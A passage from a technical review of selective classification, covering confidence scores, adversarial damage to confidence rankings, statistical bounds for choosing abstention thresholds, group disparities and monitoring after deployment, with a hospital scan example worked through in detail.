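Some methods helped on particular datasets. With a convolutional network, ConfidNet halved AURC on ordinary tissue slides, from 10.1 to 5.04, but more than doubled it on ordinary wildlife photographs, from 62.3 to 143. Averaging the softmax output over MC dropout passes often helped convolutional networks, but with the Vision Transformer it raised AURC on shifted tissue slides from 62.5 to 304. The study didn't test CRL or neighbour agreement. Zhu and colleagues found that CRL and flat minima improved the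 ranking on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but corruption is only one of the four kinds of change.

The benchmark also revealed an error in how people usually compute MSP. In 32-bit arithmetic, softmax probabilities very close to 1 round to exactly 1, so the most confident predictions tie. With two classes, this starts at a logit gap of about 17. Rounding affected 82% of the Vision Transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10 and lowered the AUROC of MSP from 94.9% to 85.9%. A new score may therefore beat a rounded MSP only because of the rounding. Jaeger and colleagues recommend computing the softmax in 64-bit precision or dividing the logits by a temperature first.

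In most later work, MSP remains hard to beat. Gogulapati found that combining embedding distance with MSP and entropy detected errors on ordinary CIFAR-10 images less well than MSP alone. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that elaborate scores rarely beat softmax baselines in careful evaluations, and cites a benchmark on shifted medical images in which no single score dominated. CANARY, by Shin and Kim, is a partial exception because it rarely ranked predictions worse than MSP did on shifted images of known classes.

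### Rejecting the unfamiliar or rejecting errors

The results reverse between the two halves of the DDU table partly because researchers disagreed about what a score should reject. Mukhoti and colleagues also used corrupted CIFAR-10 images to test novelty detection, where a score does well if it ranks every corrupted image below every clean one, and DDU did well on this test. It did badly when Postels and colleagues tested how well it identified the corrupted images that the network had misclassified.

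Suppose a system correctly classifies 95 of 100 photographs from its usual camera and 80 of 100 from a new camera. A perfect novelty detector accepts only the 100 from the usual camera, so coverage is 50%, selective risk is 5%, and a person has to check 80 photographs that the system classified correctly. A perfect failure predictor accepts only the 175 correct predictions, so coverage is 87.5% and selective risk is 0%. A test of novelty detection would count the 80 photographs that the failure predictor accepts from the new camera as mistakes.

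The two rules disagree less as accuracy on the unfamiliar inputs falls. If the second 100 photographs show unknown classes, every prediction on them is wrong, and both rules call for rejecting them all. The rules then differ only on the five errors on familiar photographs. To keep such errors from affecting the comparison, Jaeger and colleagues exclude them from their tests with unknown classes.

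They also object that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary for inputs from known classes. Labelers may disagree about whether a slightly blurred photograph counts, but anyone with the right answer can check whether the prediction was wrong. *TrustAgent-RFF* (2026) applies the same distinction to identifying radio transmitters from their signals. A model may still identify the right transmitter from a signal recorded under new conditions, but misidentify a familiar signal near the boundary between two transmitters.

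Zhu and colleagues want one score to reject both misclassified inputs and inputs from unknown classes, because both lead to wrong answers. This is the right goal for a system that has to act on its predictions. Novelty detection is still useful as a separate alarm, because a sudden rise in unfamiliar inputs may mean that a camera is broken or that the labelled examples used to set the threshold are out of date, even while most predictions are still correct.

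### Deliberate damage to the ranking

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) showed in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* that someone can also damage a confidence score deliberately. Tiny changes to the images lowered the confidence of correct predictions and raised that of errors. Every predicted class stayed the same, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the attack.

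They tested this on ImageNet without access to the attacked networks' weights. The table shows AURC multiplied by 1,000 for changes of at most 0.5% and 5% of the brightness range. The last column is the value expected from a random ranking, which is the error rate.

| Network and score | Original images | Up to 0.5% | Up to 5% | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, MSP | 69.9 | 436.9 | 456.6 | 240 |
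| Five ResNet50 networks, averaged | 63.8 | 279.1 | 381.0 | 224 |
| VGG16, MSP | 80.5 | 207.8 | 298.2 | 265 |
| VGG16, MC dropout | 86.1 | 188.9 | 261.1 | 268 |

ResNet50's accuracy stayed at 76.01%, but its confidence ranking became so much worse than random that a user would have done better accepting predictions at random than accepting only the most confident ones. After changes of at most 0.5% to the inputs, made with full access to an EfficientNet, almost all of that model's 20% most confident predictions were wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv also tested SelectiveNet, which trains a separate output for abstaining. On CIFAR-10, the error rate among the predictions it accepted rose from 0.67% to 8.29%.

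An attacker can cause the full damage with this kind of manipulation only if they know, or can guess well, which predictions are correct. Someone who wants particular applications approved, such as loan applications, may not need to know this.

Ensembles reduced the damage, and larger ones reduced it more, but the ResNet50 ensembles still ranked their predictions worse than chance. Standard adversarial training gave no significant protection, which makes sense because it aims to keep the predicted class the same, and here the class never changes. Mandelbaum and Weinshall got better results with adversarial training, but they tested on unaltered images, so their results are not evidence of protection.

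The paper that introduced ACET tested it against a different manipulation, which changes the predicted class. ACET lowered the average MSP on altered CIFAR-10 images from 1.00 to 0.63, but the AUROC for separating altered images from ordinary ones was only 0.51, about the same as guessing.

If a confidence score changes slowly as the input changes, it is possible to guarantee that small changes to an accepted input won't push its score below the acceptance threshold. *Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses this idea for novelty detection. Suppose the score can change by at most K times the size of a change in the input, and an input scores m above the threshold. Any change smaller than m/K then leaves the score above the threshold. With m = 0.8 and K = 4, the input stays accepted under any change smaller than 0.2. This holds whether or not the prediction is correct,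 so the guarantee also keeps errors accepted if they score well above the threshold.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested neither networks trained with CRL nor distance-based scores. CRL still takes its confidence from the softmax output, and nothing in its loss trains the network to resist small changes in the input, so it may not be any safer. The robustness of distance scores depends on the embedding. The distance to the nearest training example can't change by more than the embedding moves, so a small L₂ would limit how much a small input change could alter the score. But for ten residual blocks with α = 0.5, the formal bound allows the embedding to move 58 times as far as the input, which is too loose to guarantee much.

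## Choosing a score, setting a threshold and checking it

Scores fail on different kinds of input, so the choice of a score depends on what the system has to reject. Anyone who deploys one should settle four points before comparing methods:

1. What an accepted error and an abstention each cost. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that such costs are often hard to state, for instance when a self-driving car hands control back to its driver. A limit on the error rate can replace them. Sesia and Svetnik (2025), in *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon*, give the example of a cancer trial that may enrol only patients whose risk of an adverse event within three months is at most 10%.
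2. Whether the system must reject ordinary errors, unfamiliar inputs or both. If both matter, the validation data need to contain both in realistic proportions, because a good novelty detector can be a poor error detector.
3. Whether anyone can retrain the classifier. Retraining changes its predictions, so earlier tests of the classifier no longer apply.
4. Whether the system may store training embeddings. They take up memory, and privacy rules may forbid keeping data derived from individual patients.

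### Comparing the options

| Option | Requirements | Extra cost | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Softmax output | None | A first system, and the baseline for all others | Can be high on unfamiliar inputs |
| CRL or flat-minima training | Retraining on the original data | Almost none for CRL or SWA; SAM roughly doubles training time | Ordinary errors of networks trained from scratch | Uncertain gains on pretrained networks |
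| Separate estimator | Access to internal layers, and labelled examples with enough errors | A small model to train and run | A classifier that must stay unchanged | Can fail on new kinds of data or after the classifier changes |
| Distance combined with MSP | Embeddings, and often stored training examples | Memory and search time | Unfamiliar inputs, or networks whose MSP ranks poorly | Little gain where MSP is already good |

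If the system can't store individual embeddings, it can still use SIRC with the residual length, which needs only the mean and main directions of the training embeddings. An ensemble is also worth testing if the system can run several passes per prediction.

MSP is the sensible starting point because few alternatives consistently beat it. Another score should replace it only if it ranks validation predictions better overall and has a lower selective risk near the intended coverage. Traub and colleagues similarly distinguish area metrics such as AUGRC, which are for comparing methods, from selective risk, which describes a system with a fixed threshold.

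Which score is better can depend on the intended coverage. Gogulapati ranked 10,000 test predictions by entropy, and then by a combination of entropy, MSP and distance to the centre of the predicted class. The top 5,000 predictions contained 8 errors with entropy and 34 with the combination, so a user who accepts half of the predictions would get about four times as many errors with the combination. Among the top 9,000, the counts were 281 and 286, so the choice would make almost no difference to a user who accepts 90%.

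### Separate data for each decision

Gogulapati's experiment shows how many separate sets of examples a careful evaluation can need.

| Images | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 45,000 | Train the network |
| 2,000 | Choose the epoch at which to stop |
| 1,000 | Compute the class centres |
| 1,000 | Fit the combined scores and list the candidate thresholds |
| 1,000 | Choose a threshold and bound its error rate |
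| 10,000 | Test the finished system |

A system that uses MSP alone needs no data for centres or combined scores, but it still needs separate data for training, tuning, setting the threshold and final testing. Sharing data between these steps makes the system look better than it is:

- A threshold set on training examples is too lenient, because the network has already learned most of their labels. Distance scores have an additional problem. If a training example is still in the stored set, its nearest neighbour is itself, at distance 0 and with the right label.
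- Choosing a score on the data that set the threshold favours lucky scores. Suppose ten scores each accept 500 predictions with a true error rate of 2%, or 10 expected errors. If their results were independent, the luckiest would typically show only about 5 errors, an apparent rate of 1%.
- Changing the system after seeing the test results, then testing it again on the same examples, introduces the same bias into the final estimate.

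Related examples must also stay together. If scans of one patient appear in both the tuning and the test data, the test partly measures how well the system handles patients it has already seen. Several scans of one patient also provide less information than the same number of scans from different patients, so a bound that treats the scans as independent will be too low.

When labels are scarce, Rabanser and Papernot suggest averaging the threshold over several splits of the data. This makes the threshold more stable, but the simple bound below does not apply to an averaged threshold.

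### A worked threshold

Suppose a hospital has 2,000 labelled scans that it has not used for training or tuning. Before looking at the labels, it lists four possible MSP thresholds. A human check costs $1 and an accepted error costs $20.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Selective risk | Upper bound | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 2 | 0.3% | 1.0% | $1,440 |
| 0.95 | 1,100 | 6 | 0.5% | 1.1% | $1,020 |
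| 0.90 | 1,500 | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% | $800 |
| 0.80 | 1,700 | 30 | 1.8% | 2.4% | $900 |

The threshold of 0.90 costs the least, with 500 checks at $1 each and 15 errors at $20 each. This assumes that the people checking always find the right answer. If each error cost $50 instead, 0.95 would be cheapest.

The true error rate among accepted predictions could be higher than the observed 1.0%. The one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bound is the value b that solves

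Σⱼ₌₀¹⁵ C(1500, j) bʲ (1 − b)¹⁵⁰⁰⁻ʲ = 0.05,

where C(1500, j) is the number of ways to choose j predictions out of 1,500. The left side is the probability of 15 or fewer errors when the true rate is b. The solution is about 1.54%. At that rate, 1,500 accepted predictions would contain 23 errors on average, and 15 or fewer only 5% of the time.

The bound is valid if the hospital fixed the threshold of 0.90 beforehand and future scans come from the same source as the 2,000. The hospital can instead fix the number of predictions to accept. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) proves that the bound still holds if, for example, the threshold is the 1,501st highest score and only the 1,500 predictions above it count.

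An observed error rate of 1.0% on accepted predictions is not enough to establish with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. For that, a sample of 1,500 accepted predictions can contain at most 8 errors. Even a sample with no errors must contain at least 299 accepted predictions.

### Correcting for several thresholds

If the hospital picks a threshold after seeing all four results, the 95% confidence no longer applies, because each threshold had its own chance of a lucky result. Sesia and Svetnik classify this common practice as a heuristic without a guarantee.

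The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of failure by the number of thresholds. With four thresholds, each bound must hold with 98.75% confidence, and the bound for the 1,500 accepted predictions rises from 1.5% to 1.7%. All four bounds then hold simultaneously with at least 95% confidence, so the hospital can choose any of the thresholds.

Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce the number of thresholds by searching for one:

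1. Sort the m labelled examples by confidence, and use the middle score as the threshold.
2. Compute the upper bound on the error rate among accepted predictions.
3. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold to accept more. Otherwise, try a higher one.
4. Halve the remaining range each time, for ⌈log₂ m⌉ steps in total.

With 2,000 examples there are 11 steps, so each bound may fail with probability 0.05/11. If the search ends with the same 1,500 accepted predictions and 15 errors, the bound is about 1.9%. The method is still used, for example in *When should we trust the annotation?*, which applies it to identifying molecules.

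There are two reasons to be cautious about Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee. Their proof treats every threshold as fixed, but after the first step, the search chooses each threshold based on the errors it has already counted. Their published bounds also look too low. For a 1% target on CIFAR-10, they report a bound of 0.99% with 99.9% confidence. The coverage and risk they report imply about 31 errors among 3,911 accepted images, and their formula gives a bound of about 1.5% for those counts. The error rate on separate test images was 0.92%, so the target may well have been met, but these data do not guarantee it at the stated confidence.

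Listing the thresholds in advance avoids the problem with the proof. Gogulapati did this for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. In one case, MSP accepted 845 of 1,000 images, of which 15 (1.8%) were misclassified. The corrected bound was 4.04%, below the 5% target. On the test images, the same threshold accepted 84.8%, of which 2.06% were misclassified.

Calibrating on more labelled images allows higher coverage at the same target. With entropy as the score, Gogulapati could accept 70.8% of test images after calibrating on 250 images, 80.6% after 500 and 84.8% after 1,000. The combination of entropy and distance could not meet the 5% target with 250 calibration images.

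### Newer methods of risk control

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. One of its procedures needs no correction for multiple testing if the order of the tests is fixed in advance. It starts with the strictest threshold, tests each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. Suppose the hospital's target error rate is 2%. The thresholds 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 pass because their uncorrected bounds are below 2%, and 0.80 fails, so the hospital uses 0.90. The procedure then guarantees an error rate of at most 2%, not 1.5%.

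The strictest threshold, which is tested first, should accept at least a few hundred predictions. If it accepted only 100, its bound would be 3.0% even with no errors, and the procedure would stop immediately without certifying any threshold.

Another option is to choose the threshold on one half of the data and compute its bound on the other, as *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) does for answers to mathematics problems. This also needs no correction but leaves fewer examples for the bound. With 8 errors among 750 accepted predictions, the bound is 1.9%, the same as with the 11-step search.

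Some recent methods control the error rate only on average over possible calibration sets. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) chooses the lowest threshold whose selective risk on the calibration data meets the target. With a target of 2%, the lowest of the hospital's four thresholds to qualify would be 0.80, which accepts 200 more scans than 0.90. Choosing a threshold this way tends to underestimate its risk, so the method lowers the target by an amount that depends on how much the threshold moves when one example is left out.

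On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a 10% error target, this correction was 0.6 percentage points. It raised accuracy among accepted predictions from just below the required 90% to slightly above it. *Learn then Test* was much more conservative. An average guarantee suits an organisation that sets many thresholds and cares about their overall error rate. A hospital that sets one threshold and keeps it for a year has more reason to want the high-probability guarantee, because its calibration set may happen to be unrepresentative.

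It also matters which risk a guarantee bounds. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) bounds the generalised risk instead of the selective risk. In the example, the generalised risk is 15/2,000 = 0.75% and the selective risk is 1.0%, so a 1% target is easier to meet for the generalised risk.

### One error rate can hide very different groups

All these guarantees cover accepted predictions as a group. Suppose the hospital's 2,000 scans come from two scanners.

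| Scanner | Scans | Errors | Accepted | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer | 1,800 | 72 (4.0%) | 1,350 | 6 (0.4%) |
| Older | 200 | 16 (8.0%) | 150 | 9 (6.0%) |
| Both | 2,000 | 88 (4.4%) | 1,500 | 15 (1.0%) |

The overall bound of 1.5% can be correct even when accepted predictions from the older scanner are wrong six times as often as average. Abstaining reduced the error rate for both scanners, but the gap between them grew from 4.0 to 5.6 points. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) warns that this failure is easy to overlook because average accuracy usually improves. It also found that abstaining can work well for all groups if the classifier is equally accurate on each of them before it abstains.

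The hospital could set a higher threshold for the older scanner or send all its scans to a person. A separate threshold needs its own labelled data. The 95% bound for the older scanner is about 10%, and a 2% bound would take at least 149 accepted scans with no errors. A group with no errors among 30 accepted predictions still has a bound of 9.5%. Checking many groups also requires a correction, as checking many thresholds does.

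Checks by class should use both the predicted and the true class. If most patients are healthy, only 1% of accepted "healthy" predictions may be wrong even if the system misses a third of the tumours among the scans it accepts. In Gogulapati's test set, the network recognised 97.1% of cars but only 83.7% of cats, and its most common confusions were between cats and dogs. For two-class problems, *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) controls both false alarms and misses by setting two thresholds and abstaining between them.

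These checks can find only groups that someone has recorded. If nobody had recorded which scanner produced each scan, the table above would be impossible to make.

Reviewing the most confident errors can reveal such groups. For example, many of the 50 errors with the highest scores might come from one scanner, show the same artefact or have wrong labels. This doesn't show how common each cause is, because the review covers only errors. To estimate that, the hospital has to count the same feature among correct predictions too. Correcting labels only where the classifier disagreed with them also biases the measured error rate, because it can lower the rate but never raise it, so a random sample of correct predictions needs the same review.

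### Monitoring after deployment

Coverage is the easiest quantity to monitor because it needs no labels. The hospital expects to accept 75% of scans. If nothing has changed, coverage on a day with 1,000 scans would usually be within about 3 points of that, including the uncertainty from the original 2,000. A fall to 65% would be a clear sign of change. It would also raise the number of human checks from 250 to 350 a day, so the hospital needs a plan for the extra work.

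A rise in coverage deserves the same attention, because MSP can rise even when accuracy does not. Coverage can also stay at 75% while the error rate rises, for instance if a new scanner makes the network confidently wrong on scans it would have accepted anyway. Rabanser and Papernot recommend statistical tests that compare the embeddings of new inputs with those of earlier ones. These tests can detect changes that leave coverage the same, but they may also flag harmless changes, and they miss changes in the correct answers if the inputs look the same as before.

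To check whether accepted predictions are still correct, the hospital has to have experts label a random sample of accepted scans, ideally without seeing the predictions. The people who check rejected scans produce labels every day, but those labels are little help in judging the accepted ones. Complaints are also not enough, because they include only errors that somebody noticed.

The sample has to be large enough to detect a rise in the error rate. Suppose the rate among accepted scans rises from 1% to 3%. A sample of 100 scans would contain 3 errors on average, but about 5% of such samples would contain none. With 500 scans, the hospital could raise an alarm at 10 or more errors. It would then detect the rise about 93% of the time, and about 3% of samples would trigger a false alarm when the rate was still 1%. With weekly samples, it should expect one or two false alarms a year.

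Even 500 scans would include only about 50 from the older scanner, too few to detect anything but a large change there. Sampling more heavily from small or high-risk groups helps, as long as the overall estimate weights each group by its real share. If labels take months to arrive, as they can for disease outcomes, a problem can also go undetected for that long.

If the classifier, the input preprocessing or the confidence score changes, the hospital needs to set a new threshold and test it again, because the old bound applies only to the old system. Rabanser and Papernot also advise documenting what happens to rejected cases. They warn that an institution could deliberately abstain on people it would rather not serve. Error rates among accepted predictions would not reveal this, so the hospital should also compare coverage between groups and check how long rejected patients wait for a decision.
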